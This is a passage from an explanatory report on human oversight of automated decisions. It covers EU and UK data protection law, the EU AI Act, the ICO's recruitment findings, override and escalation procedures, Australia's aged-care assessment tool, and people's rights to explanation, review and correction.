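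Laux and Ruschemeier reject the argument that a provider has done its duty once it has made awareness possible, even if nobody became aware. Article 14(1) requires that people can oversee the system *effectively*, and that word has no meaning if nobody checks whether a measure worked. This is their best argument, and it would turn a weak duty into a fairly strong one if a court or regulator accepted it.

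A stronger duty could lead staff to rely too little on the system. A provider that fears fines for over-reliance may design its system to express doubt everywhere, so that staff reject even correct outputs. Those mistakes would harm the deployer and the people it decides about. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore want the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI, including biases against software. Testing each oversight arrangement empirically would be ideal, but they doubt that lawmakers will require it for every high-risk system.

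Complying with the AI Act does not guarantee compliance with Article 22 either. The EU's data protection bodies suggested in 2021 that qualified human oversight could ensure respect for Article 22, but Laux and Ruschemeier argue that SCHUFA rules out relying on such oversight. Articles 14 and 26 of the Act concern how the provider designs the system and how the deployer organises its staff, whereas the court looked at the entire process that produced the decision. An office could have a well-designed screen and trained, fully authorised caseworkers who still simply follow the label.

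### The UK's "meaningful human involvement" test

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 with four new articles. They took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Leiu's *Automated decision-making* (2026).

- Article 22A contains the definitions. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and significant if it has legal or similarly significant effects.
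- Article 22B restricts automated decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records.
- Article 22C lists the safeguards for all significant automated decisions, whether or not they use sensitive data. They include a way for people to obtain human intervention and contest the result.
- Article 22D lets the government make further rules, including on what counts as meaningful involvement.

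The Data Protection Act sets a parallel test for police and other law enforcement bodies. Under *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), they must consider how far profiling produced the decision when they judge whether a person's involvement was meaningful.

Failing the test now has different consequences in the UK and the EU. *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), an impact assessment by the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, describes the UK reform as a move from prohibition to safeguards. An EU organisation whose human check fails the test needs one of the three exceptions, while a British one may usually carry on if it provides the safeguards. If the British organisation did not realise it needed them, however, it will already have broken the law.

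Under the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, the test is whether a person can exercise real influence over a decision before it is applied, and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Applying the system's result without considering whether it was appropriate does not count, and neither does work on the system's design. Recruiters may choose which qualities a tool rewards, for example, but they do so long before anyone applies and cannot affect what happens to a particular person.

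Before applying the test, an organisation has to identify the decision correctly. ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) warns that getting this wrong makes it easier to look for human involvement at the wrong point. For instance, a hospital may say that doctors decide on treatment, while software alone has decided which patients wait longest to see a doctor. The ICO treats that triage as an automated decision.

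### What the ICO found in recruitment

To examine how employers apply this distinction, the ICO spoke with 30 of them between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Most thought they were using decision support. They required hiring managers to review candidates' scores, usually on a dashboard, and to select by hand who advanced to the next stage. But the ICO concluded from the evidence it saw that, in practice, employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

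Employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on scores when there were many applications. The problem was mainly with candidates who scored badly. The ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at these candidates' results or answers.

The ICO's case study describes a tool that rates each candidate red, amber or green and gives the manager a copy of the candidate's answers. The manager is trained to review all the scores, but she concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. According to the ICO, she has rubber-stamped the red rejections, so they are solely automated decisions.

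A manager like this may work hard. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people apply and the tool rates 100 green, 300 amber and 600 red. She spends five minutes on each green candidate and two seconds on each red one. The green candidates take her more than eight hours, and an auditor who sampled the successful applications would find careful notes. She rejects all 600 red candidates after spending 20 minutes on them in total. Nobody will discover the good candidates among them, because the employer never sees how they would have done.

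The legal test therefore applies to each decision. The ICO says human involvement "must be applied to every candidate, not just those who score highly". In its example of a process that passes, a recruiter reviews all the scores, profiles and answers, considers the tool's recommendations alongside other material such as CVs, and then decides on each person. Sarah, the invented manager in the government toolkit described earlier, read every candidate's score and rationale but might still fail the test because she checked none of them against the application.

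Evidence from thirty employers cannot show how common the problem is across the economy, and the ICO's published key finding is that many are "likely" relying on solely automated decisions. Other evidence is mixed. In a survey of 1,000 HR and talent professionals by the background-checking company Zinc, which the ICO cites, 37% reported automating rejections entirely. In government research on organisations that use AI, 84% said they checked automated outputs and 67% reported significant checking.

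Those last figures come from the ICO's impact assessment, which also reports that only 1% of UK businesses handling digital personal data said they used automated decision-making in 2024. The assessment suggests that the figure is low because many systems only support decisions, with a person involved. The recruitment findings suggest another explanation, that some businesses make automated decisions without recognising them. Surveys that ask organisations to classify their own systems cannot distinguish between these explanations.

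The ICO says employers can either make sure that a person is meaningfully involved in the decision about every candidate, or accept that they are making automated decisions and apply the safeguards. In the invented example, giving the other 900 candidates five minutes each would take another 75 hours, which is most of the time the tool was supposed to save. The safeguards take less time if few people use them, but they rely on rejected candidates to notice that something may have gone wrong and ask for a review. Article 22B can also rule out the second option where the tool uses sensitive data.

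An employer must provide either real human review or the safeguards. The manager who glances at candidates marked red gives them no real review, and the employer doesn't offer them the safeguards because it calls this process decision support.

The ICO's general guidance on these rules, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), may still change. The ICO published it as a consultation draft on 31 March 2026. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, the consultation closed on 29 May, the ICO said the final version would follow in the summer, and a statutory code is not expected to take effect until 2027. Courts will have to take the code into account in relevant cases.

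### Uber's drivers and Austria's jobseekers

Two court rulings on Uber show how much depends on evidence. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated after its software detected signs of fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases. The court was not persuaded that their role was much more than symbolic, and treated the deactivations as automated decisions. A lower court had accepted Uber's account of the same process two years earlier, so reasonable judges can disagree about a check they know only from a company's description.

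The Austrian case concerned software that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work and sorted the jobseekers into three groups, which affected the support they received. Advisers at the public employment service could change the grouping. In December 2023, soon after SCHUFA, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court sent the case back to a lower court, because the estimate could itself be an automated decision if it largely determined what advisers did. In September 2025 the lower court ruled for the employment service, relying on the controls on how advisers used the result.

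In both cases a person stood between the software and the outcome, but the cases differed in what the organisation could show about that person's work. A court will want to test a policy stating that "a human makes the final decision". An office that wants its check to survive a challenge should therefore keep its instructions to staff, its training records, its reviewers' reasons and examples of outputs they changed.

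A regulator may find that there was no human check at all, not even a symbolic one. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, partly for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022 over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator that had received the drivers' complaint, cites a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber disputes this, and a spokesperson quoted in Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* called the fine disproportionate and said the company's policies include human reviews. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* notes that Uber has stopped the violations and appealed, and that no court has given a final ruling.

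### Public bodies must keep an open mind

Public bodies in the UK must also obey a rule much older than this software. When Parliament gives an official discretion, she may follow a policy but must not apply it so rigidly that she refuses to consider exceptions. Lawyers call such rigidity "fettering discretion".

In the leading case, from 1970, British Oxygen asked for an investment grant after spending more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The ministry refused because it had a policy of not giving grants for items costing less than £25. The House of Lords allowed the refusal because a ministry that handles many applications may adopt a firm policy as long as it remains willing to listen to anyone with something new to say, and the ministry had listened to British Oxygen.

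A score can work like the £25 limit. If a council tells its caseworkers to refuse every discretionary payment with a red label, it has adopted a rigid policy, and a claimant could ask a court to quash the refusal. The same may be true if the written policy allows exceptions but staff never make any. This rule covers some decisions that data protection law does not, because it applies even when software didn't take the decision alone or the effect wasn't significant. If a caseworker reads the folder herself but believes she has to follow the label, her decision may fail under both rules.

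The rule protects discretion, so it helps only where the law gives the caseworker some. If regulations fix a payment by a formula, the caseworker has no exception to consider, and a claimant whose income was miscalculated has to argue that the office got the facts or the law wrong.

### Rules in other countries

Canada and the United States treat human involvement in government decisions mainly as a duty. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers federal systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them, and grades them from level I to level IV by their likely impact. At levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision. In the US, memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI in federal agencies. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with significant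 effects on, for example, someone's rights or access to services. As with the SCHUFA test, a tool can qualify even if an official signs the decision.

| Rule | Legal role of the human check | What the check requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Article 22 | Takes a decision out of the prohibition | The outcome must not depend mainly on the automated result | Now |
| EU: AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | A duty for high-risk systems | A system that people can understand, override and stop; overseers with competence, training, authority and support | From 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products |
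| UK: UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Takes a decision out of the rules on automated decisions | Real influence before the decision applies, with authority, discretion and competence to change it | Since 5 February 2026 |
| Canada: Directive on Automated Decision-Making | A duty at impact levels III and IV | A person takes the final decision | Now, for federal bodies |
| US: memorandum M-25-21 | A duty for high-impact AI | Trained operators, and oversight suited to the use | Agencies had until April 2026 to comply |

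## How should a process for staff to override and escalate be built?

Even with the training and authority that the law requires, a caseworker may not know what to do about a doubtful red label. She needs a procedure that covers what to check, what she may decide alone and where to report a fault. The EDPS lists false assumptions that organisations make about human oversight, and separately recommends measures to make oversight work. It does not match the two lists item by item, but most of the assumptions correspond to a recommended measure.

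| False assumption | Measure that answers it |
|---|---|
| Staff have the authority to decide | Treat oversight as a real safeguard, so that staff can override without fearing the consequences |
| Staff know what to do | Train them on the tool's known failures and on when and how to intervene |
| Staff are able to do the task | Give them enough time for each review, and stable, healthy working conditions |
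| Staff have "fitting intentions", meaning that they want to reduce the risk to the people affected | Define roles clearly and build a culture of accountability |
| Staff can make up for a defective system | Test and improve the system, and look for the causes of a failure beyond the person at the screen |

### Decide which outputs need review

In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), 12 people oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every test, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes, concentrate on borderline grades, or pick tests that were easy and enjoyable to mark. The workshops did not measure which approach caught the most errors, but the last preference suggests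 that an organisation should not let reviewers choose which cases to check.

A benefits office could require staff to review fully every output that would withhold or reduce a payment, and a random sample of the rest. The sample should include claims without a label, because omission errors occur in those claims.

The office could also add claims for which the tool probably had poor data. Gaube and colleagues give the example of software that transcribes recorded job interviews and scores the applicants. Poor sound makes the transcript less accurate, especially for people whose first language is not English, and may lower their scores. The hiring manager therefore has a tool that monitors sound quality and transcription errors and warns of problems. The benefits office could show a similar warning whenever a payslip contains a one-off payment. This would catch some errors that a confidence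 score misses.

Some tools also choose which cases staff see. The UK Home Office told the ICO that its Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) product recommends the next immigration action to consider, so that staff spend less time searching for records. An official could review every recommendation carefully and still never open a record that the tool's rules left out. Organisations using such a tool therefore need to sample the excluded records too.

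### Name the reviewers and give them authority

Each output needs one named reviewer. Gaube and colleagues documented the roles in their hiring example and found that two people were formally responsible for oversight, so each might have left the problem to the other.

The reviewer also needs the power to change the result. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

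Giving staff the formal power to override may not be enough either. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software that sorted jobseekers into three categories with different levels of support. Advisers could override the category, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. The EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

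Senior management should set out the reviewer's authority to override in a written rule that local managers cannot withdraw. The rule might say that a caseworker may reject any red label and release the payment without approval. Her manager may examine the decision afterwards but may not ban overrides or set a quota for them.

### Set the time and supply other evidence

The time a review needs depends on the question. The EDPS points out that someone can quickly confirm that a photograph shows a person driving, but needs longer to judge whether it shows an offence. An office can time a few careful reviews of its own claims to check whether it has enough staff.

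If 200 claims a day need review and each review takes 12 minutes, the office needs 40 hours of caseworker time a day. Five caseworkers who each spend six hours a day on reviews provide only 30, so they will either build up a backlog or cut each review to nine minutes. The office has to hire more staff, review fewer claims or use the tool for fewer decisions. If it does none of these, its caseworkers will decide for themselves which checks to skip.

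Staff also need evidence that the tool did not use. If the screen shows only the wage record the software used to calculate income, a caseworker can check the arithmetic but not whether the software interpreted the record correctly. To check that, she needs the payslips, the landlord's letter and permission to phone the claimant. The call screeners in Allegheny County could open the original records, which may be why they noticed so many wrong scores.

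### Define how to accept, change, reject or refer

| Action | When the caseworker uses it | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The documents support the output | Notes which document she checked, and lets the decision take effect |
| Change | The output is partly wrong, such as an incorrect amount | Works out the figure from the documents instead of adjusting the tool's figure |
| Reject | The documents contradict the output, or it has no bearing on the decision | Decides the claim as if the output did not exist |
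| Refer | She cannot tell, or lacks the expertise or authority | Sends the claim to a named colleague, who must decide by a fixed date |

The office has to decide in advance what happens to a payment while someone else reviews the claim. If it withholds the payment, the claimant goes without money because the caseworker had doubts, and a considerate caseworker may avoid referring the claim to prevent this.

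A process can also favour the tool's output, even if nobody intended it, by making rejection take more effort than acceptance. In the office described at the start, accepting a label took one click but rejecting it required a typed reason. If a caseworker has 15 doubtful labels a day and needs two minutes to type each reason, rejecting them all takes half an hour, while accepting them takes a few seconds.

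Requiring reasons only for overrides also distorts the records. Managers can then question only overrides, because wrongly accepted labels have no recorded reasons to examine. The EDPS overlooks this when it describes what operators should learn in training. It mentions that they might have to explain why they rejected an output, but not why they accepted one.

A simple remedy is to ask staff for the same short entry whether they accept or override the tool's recommendation, such as the document that settled the matter. It may be better to ask for more explanation when a mistake would do more harm. Staff would then have to give a written reason for withholding someone's rent money, whether or not the tool recommended it, but not for releasing an ordinary payment. Staff can fall back on stock phrases under either rule, so someone has to check a sample of the reasons against the files.

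### A tool that assessors cannot override

Australia's aged-care system prevents most overrides. When an older person applies for government-funded care at home, an assessor interviews them and enters the answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool, which assigns the person one of eight funding levels. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that since November 2025 assessors have been unable to change the level, even when it conflicts with their clinical judgement. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* notes an exception for a small set of pre-defined circumstances. Outside those, the funding level is in effect a solely automated decision, although a person gathers the facts.

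Staff had reason to expect that they could override the tool, because guidance from May 2025 explicitly allowed assessors to accept or adjust its results, according to HelloCare (2025). Yet The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports evidence to a Senate inquiry that the government decided to remove the override in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, apparently before the guidance was issued.

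Liao counts 989 requests for review since the tool became mandatory, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25 under the old system. By early June the department had finalised 606 of them. It changed or set aside 132 decisions and upheld 92, so it altered about 59% of the decisions it ruled on. Most of the other requests were withdrawn or had no legal standing. People who ask for a review are not typical, and these figures do not show whether the rules or the assessor's entries were at fault. Still, an assessor with an override could have corrected some of these results before they took effect, instead of leaving the older person to ask for a correction. A difference of one level is worth between $5,300 and $20,000 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*.

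In HelloCare's *Aged Care Minister claims algorithm doesn’t replace assessors* (2026), the minister, Sam Rae, defends the tool by saying that it relies on assessors to document their advice first. That is true, but supplying the facts does not give assessors any power to reject the tool's conclusion. The department also stresses that the tool follows fixed rules and is not artificial intelligence, but fixed rules can be wrong too.

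The government has since added an escalation route for complex cases. Assessors can revise what they enter, but Liao reports that the algorithm still determines the funding. An assessor who is sure the level is wrong but can change only the inputs might therefore be tempted to adjust the answers until the level comes out right, and the fault would then not appear in the records.

In October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports that he called for a change in the law to let assessors override the algorithm. According to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, he also doubted the referral route announced in July was enough. Ministers conceded that the system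 "isn't always getting it right" and said an independent review would appear in the first half of 2027. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) adds that the government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. A Senate committee has since called for an override too, according to *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026).

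### The case for limiting overrides

The Australian government had a serious aim in wanting consistent results for thousands of people. If assessors can override the result, two people with the same needs may receive different funding because one assessor is more generous. Reviewers may also favour people who argue well or who resemble them. Most of the bail judges described earlier made worse predictions than the tool when they overrode it.

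But a consistent result can still be wrong. A tool that misreads back wages will make the same mistake for everyone who has them. In Australia, the dispute is partly about the rules themselves. Hindustan Times points out that experts estimated how much support each set of answers called for, and that nobody has published evidence linking those levels of support to how well people fared. The Australian tool also combines 11 instruments, each with its own error rate.

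One way to limit overrides without abolishing them is to require a second approval. Requiring it for every override would bring back the friction described above, so the organisation should reserve it for decisions where favouritism or error would do most damage, such as large payments. The approver should reach a view before seeing the first person's answer. Approval also needs a deadline, because otherwise a manager who dislikes overrides can block them by doing nothing.

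Reason codes are a lighter control. The caseworker picks a reason for the override from a short list, for example "tool misread a document", "tool lacked information" or "exception under policy". Managers can see whether one caseworker makes exceptions for pensioners far more often than for young parents with similar claims. The codes also separate faults in the tool from disagreements about policy, which need different remedies. A caseworker in a hurry may pick the first code on the list, so an auditor should check some of the codes against the files.

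The list must include "other", with space to explain. Australia's pre-defined exceptions show the danger of a closed list, which can't include a fault such as "tool mistook back pay for salary" until somebody has discovered it. These controls are sensible, but the research described so far does not test whether they make overrides fairer or more accurate.

### What an override record contains

The record should let a stranger reconstruct the decision months later. This one covers the claim with the misread back wages.

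| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim and reviewer | Claim 4471; caseworker 12 |
| Opened and decided | 14 April, 10:04 and 10:15 |
| Software version | 3.2 |
| Output shown | "High risk: declared income probably too low" |
| Data behind the output | Wage record for March: £1,500 |
| Action | Reject |
| Final decision | Monthly income of £900; release the housing payment |
| Evidence checked | March payslip: £900 salary and £600 marked "back pay"; call to employer |
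| Reason code | Tool misread a document |
| Explanation | One-off payment counted as monthly salary |
| Second approval | Not required |
| Suspected fault in the system? | Yes; may affect anyone with back pay |
| Sent to | System owner, 14 April |
| Reply due | 21 April |
| Outcome | Left open until the system owner replies |

The software can fill in the first five rows. For an accepted output, the caseworker has to enter only the action, the final decision and the evidence checked.

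The question about a suspected fault lets a caseworker who corrects one claim warn the office that others may be wrong. She should be able to answer "yes" without proof, since she sees only her own claims. The record also contains personal data about the claimant and information about the caseworker's performance, so the office should restrict who can read it and say in advance what managers may use it for.

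### From one override to a corrected system

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into three layers. In the real-time layer, someone halts, changes or overrides a single output before it does harm. In the systemic layer, someone reviews many outputs and changes the software, the task or the way people work with it. In the compliance layer, someone enforces legal and contractual duties. People in each layer monitor, assess the risk, decide what to do and intervene. They can also pass information or requests to another layer, and one person may work in more than one layer.

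In the framework's radiology example, a radiologist notices a false result, corrects the report and reports the pattern she has seen. A clinical safety officer reviews similar cases. A governance committee may then restrict the tool to certain groups of patients, while the clinical lead suspends it for the affected conditions and tells the vendor about the fault.

In the benefits office, the caseworker's override on 14 April protects one claimant. The caseworker's record of it goes to the system owner, who searches for other overrides with the same code and finds nine from a two-week period, all involving back pay. If caseworkers catch 30% of wrong labels, as team A did in the earlier example, there were probably about 30 wrong labels, including those the caseworkers missed. He therefore searches the wage records for every claim with a one-off payment, warns all caseworkers the same day and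 sends such claims for manual calculation until the provider has fixed the software.

The compliance officer checks whether the office has withheld money unlawfully and whether the provider has broken its contract. She can insist on action if the system owner would rather wait for the next update. The office needs a separate procedure for suspending a tool and correcting its past decisions.

Someone also has to decide how many similar overrides should trigger an investigation. Suppose a reason code normally appears twice a week. If these overrides occur independently, six or more will appear by chance in about 1.7% of weeks. A trigger of six would therefore cause slightly under one false alarm a year for that code, and about nine a year for ten such codes, which is probably still manageable for the system owner.

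A trigger based only on the number of overrides may miss a widespread error if staff seldom override, or a rare error that does serious harm in a single case. One credible report of serious harm should therefore go to the system owner at once, whatever the count.

The office should then tell the caseworker what it found. Participants in workshops run by Faas and colleagues wanted to contribute meaningfully and exchange views with other overseers. A caseworker who reports three faults and hears nothing may reasonably stop reporting them. The reply should say whether there was a fault, what will change and when. If she was wrong, it should explain why, so that she handles the next similar claim correctly.

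### Targets, blame and protection for staff

A good procedure will fail if managers reward staff for ignoring it. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and often issued debt notices when the figures differed. According to the EDPS, staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many processed them without doing so properly because policies and performance targets put volume ahead of accuracy. Gaube and colleagues also warn against productivity targets that reward staff for accepting the system's outputs quickly.

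A benefits office that counts closed claims creates a milder version of the same incentive. A caseworker who investigates a label for 20 minutes, or refers a difficult claim, appears less productive than a colleague who accepts ten labels in that time. The office could count a justified referral as completed work and measure accuracy on a sample of accepted and overridden labels.

Fear of blame also encourages staff to accept the system's labels. A caseworker who rejects a label can be blamed personally if the claim proves fraudulent, while one who accepts a wrong label can say that she followed the system.

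But following the system may not protect her either. Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but in an automated system, as the EDPS explains, the nearest human operator is harmed while the technology's reputation is protected. A caseworker with nine minutes per claim and no access to the payslips is in this position, because her signature makes her responsible for an error she had little chance of finding.

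Sometimes the person at the controls is partly at fault. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. US investigators found that her distraction kept her from acting in time, and that Uber's system did not do enough to ensure she was watching the road. Punishing only the driver would not have fixed the second problem.

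The EDPS therefore wants the causes of a failure to be analysed. Gaube and colleagues list conditions for successful monitoring and intervention that can guide this analysis. If a caseworker accepted the wrong label on the back-pay claim, the payslip may have been missing from the folder or displayed where she did not notice it. She may have read "back pay" without realising that it was a one-off payment. Or she may have known the label was wrong but lacked permission to release the money, or faced a two-day wait for someone who could. Retraining her would fix only the misunderstanding, and the office is responsible for removing the other causes.

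Several rules would protect staff who override an output or report a fault. The office can promise in writing not to discipline anyone for an honest override that turns out to be wrong, provided they checked the evidence and recorded their reason. Managers should judge the override by what the staff member could have known at the time. The promise should not cover discrimination or invented evidence.

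Staff also need a way to report faults that bypasses their own manager. In the Polish job centres that prohibited overrides, an adviser could hardly have relied on the manager who prohibited them to act on a report. The compliance officer is well placed to receive these reports, and should be able to see the original even if a manager has closed it. Whistleblowing law may protect someone who discloses unlawful conduct, but it is a poor substitute for an internal route because staff first notice most faults as a small doubt about one claim.

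## How can the people affected get an output reviewed and corrected?

A man applies for housing support, which the benefits office pays to anyone who earns less than £1,200 a month. He earns £900, but in March his employer also paid him £600 in back wages. The software treats the £1,500 total as his monthly salary and recommends refusal. A caseworker accepts the recommendation without opening his payslip, and the office writes to tell him that his income is too high.

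Because the caseworker checked nothing, this counts as a solely automated decision, and in the UK Article 22C applies. This article, in the UK GDPR chapter *Rights of the data subject*, requires the office to give him information about the decision and let him make representations (put his side of the case), obtain human intervention and contest the decision. It does not specify how the office must do this. The UK regulator, the ICO, gives detailed advice in *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) (ADM is automated decision-making). That advice is part of the draft guidance described earlier, which the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still lists as forthcoming.

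### Finding out that software was used

Applicants are unlikely to question software they don't know about. Under the draft guidance, an organisation must tell people about every significant decision that software alone makes about them, and explain how to challenge it. The ICO wants this explanation to come with the decision.

However, an office that believes its caseworker took the decision will not send this information, so the applicant needs rights that do not depend on how the office classifies its process. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London's councils, points to the general right to object. If someone objects to a public body using their data for a public task, the body must stop unless it has compelling grounds that override their rights. Shoosmiths argues that this leads to human review in practice, because somebody has to consider the objection.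 But that person may consider only whether the office should use the software, without reopening the refusal.

A benefits claimant in Britain can usually also ask for a reconsideration and then appeal to an independent tribunal, whether or not software was involved in the decision. The time limit is normally a month, and a data protection request doesn't extend it, so it is safer to make both requests at the same time.

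The EU's AI Act will require deployers to tell people when a listed high-risk system makes decisions about them or helps staff make those decisions. Lawmakers have postponed this duty to 2 December 2027.

### Getting reasons he can use

"Your income is too high" gives the applicant nothing to correct. He needs a letter like this one:

> Our software calculated your monthly income as £1,500 from your employer's wage record for March. The limit is £1,200. If £1,500 is not your usual monthly income, please send us a payslip or phone us.

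He can see at once what went wrong. The ICO asks for this kind of detail in its draft guidance. The organisation must explain the outcome in the person's own case, not just repeat a privacy notice. It should say which factors contributed, whether profiling was involved and whether data from another organisation influenced the result. The ICO also wants systems to keep an audit trail of the main decision points, because staff can't explain a result they can't reconstruct.

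The leading EU case, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), concerns a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month. An operator in Austria refused the contract to a customer, CK, because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her credit as too poor. According to the judgment, the company had told her that it gave certain data about her "equal weighting", and the information it supplied suggested that she was in fact creditworthy. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought that, to check the calculation, she should receive the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers.

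The EU court held that people have a right to an explanation mainly so that they can give their view of a decision and contest it. The explanation must therefore let them understand which of their data the company used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step does this. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how much a change in their data would have changed the result.

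For our applicant, that explanation might be "You would have qualified with an income below £1,200." This is clear, but on its own it could make him think he narrowly missed out or needs to earn less. To spot the mistake, he needs to see the £1,500 income on file. The Court of Justice of the European Union treats access to the data as a separate part of the same right, so a helpful office should supply both the explanation and the data.

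If a company says that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). National law can't set a general rule that excludes trade secrets from the right of access.

Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the ruling builds on SCHUFA. CK could therefore seek an explanation from the company that scored her, even though it was the phone operator that had refused her. The ruling does not bind British courts, but they may take it into account.

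Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain what role the system played and the main elements of the decision. The right applies even when a human makes the decision, so it could help people whose cases fall outside the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. But it does not include a right to a new decision, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation.

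It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 of the EU AI Act yet. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that lawmakers postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so read literally, it has applied since August 2026. But it depends on the definition of a high-risk system, which is in one of the postponed sections. A deployer that can explain its decisions under the GDPR should have little trouble complying under either reading.

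### Submitting facts and obtaining a fresh decision

The applicant now has to tell the office about the back pay. The draft guidance says people must have a chance to give their view and supply information that the organisation missed. Organisations should make this quick and easy, taking into account people's needs and how soon the effects become hard to reverse. An applicant with rent due on Friday should be able to phone the office or bring in a payslip without first creating an online account.

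Human intervention means that a person reviews the decision after it is made and can change it. The reviewer should have suitable training, the authority to change the result, and access to the original facts and anything new the applicant has supplied. The organisation should record how the reviewer carried out the review. Routine spot checks don't satisfy this safeguard, because the applicant must be able to start the review. In practice, a single complaint may use all the rights at once, so applicants need not know which one they are exercising.

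The office must act without undue delay and within a month at most. It may take another two months if the request is complex or the person has made several, but it must tell them within the first month and explain why. That limit is too long for someone who cannot pay their rent, so the office should set a shorter one for urgent cases and perhaps pay them in the meantime.

The second reviewer can over-rely on the software just as the first did. She sees the same £1,500 on the screen, and she may also defer to the colleague who accepted it. The draft guidance requires a real review but does not say that a different person must carry it out or that the output should be hidden. Three precautions would help:

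- **Someone else decides.** The first caseworker has a reason to defend her decision. In Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older Americans choose in place of the traditional public scheme, the rules require someone who was not involved in the original refusal to reconsider it.
- **She starts from the original evidence.** A summary that says "monthly income: £1,500" repeats the mistake, while the payslip shows what the £1,500 consists of.
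- **She records a first view before she sees the score.** This is the cognitive forcing design discussed earlier, used on a contested claim.

She can't be completely blind to the earlier result. She knows from his complaint that the office refused him, and his letter may quote the £1,500. She may also misread the payslip as the software did, although his explanation of the back pay makes that less likely. The experiments on cognitive forcing tested first decisions, not appeals, so the size of the benefit here is uncertain.

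Judging a case before seeing the algorithm's output takes much less staff time if reviewers do it only on appeal than if staff do it for every case. Suppose an office handles 10,000 claims a year and 50 people contest the result. Judging every claim unaided, at 12 minutes each, would take 2,000 hours, while spending half an hour on each contested claim would take 25 hours.

A good review process may also help the office in court. Shoosmiths notes that when the Austrian court ruled for the employment service in the case about its jobseeker software, a right to independent review was one of the controls that counted against treating the process as solely automated.

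Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to explain how and why they reached a decision, and to tell people how they can challenge it. This applies even when software only assists an official, so applicants do not have to show that the official had no meaningful involvement. But the directive relies on whatever appeal already exists for that kind of decision, whereas Article 22C requires the organisation to provide a way to contest the decision. Telling people about an existing appeal helps only a little if the appeal is slow or narrow.

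### Correcting every copy

The reviewer finds the back pay and approves the claim. By then the office may have sent its original figure to the council tax team and a shared fraud database. The team or the database's users could act on that figure next month.

Under both the EU and UK versions of the GDPR, people can have inaccurate personal data corrected. The organisation must then tell everyone it disclosed the data to about the correction, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If the person asks, it must also tell them who those recipients are. Asking is worthwhile because the person can then check that each recipient has made the change.

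A wrong income figure is fairly easy to correct under this rule, but a label such as "high risk" is harder. The office may argue that the label is a prediction, and that a prediction isn't inaccurate merely because it turned out wrong. The applicant's best answer is that the income figure behind the label was false. The office should then withdraw the label everywhere, or at least attach a note to it.

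Correcting the stored figure may not be enough either. The wage record correctly shows that his employer paid him £1,500 in March, so the software will probably make the same mistake if it scores him again in April. The office needs to mark the £600 as a one-off payment in the data the software reads, and to pay the support he has missed.

### How often people appeal, and how often they win

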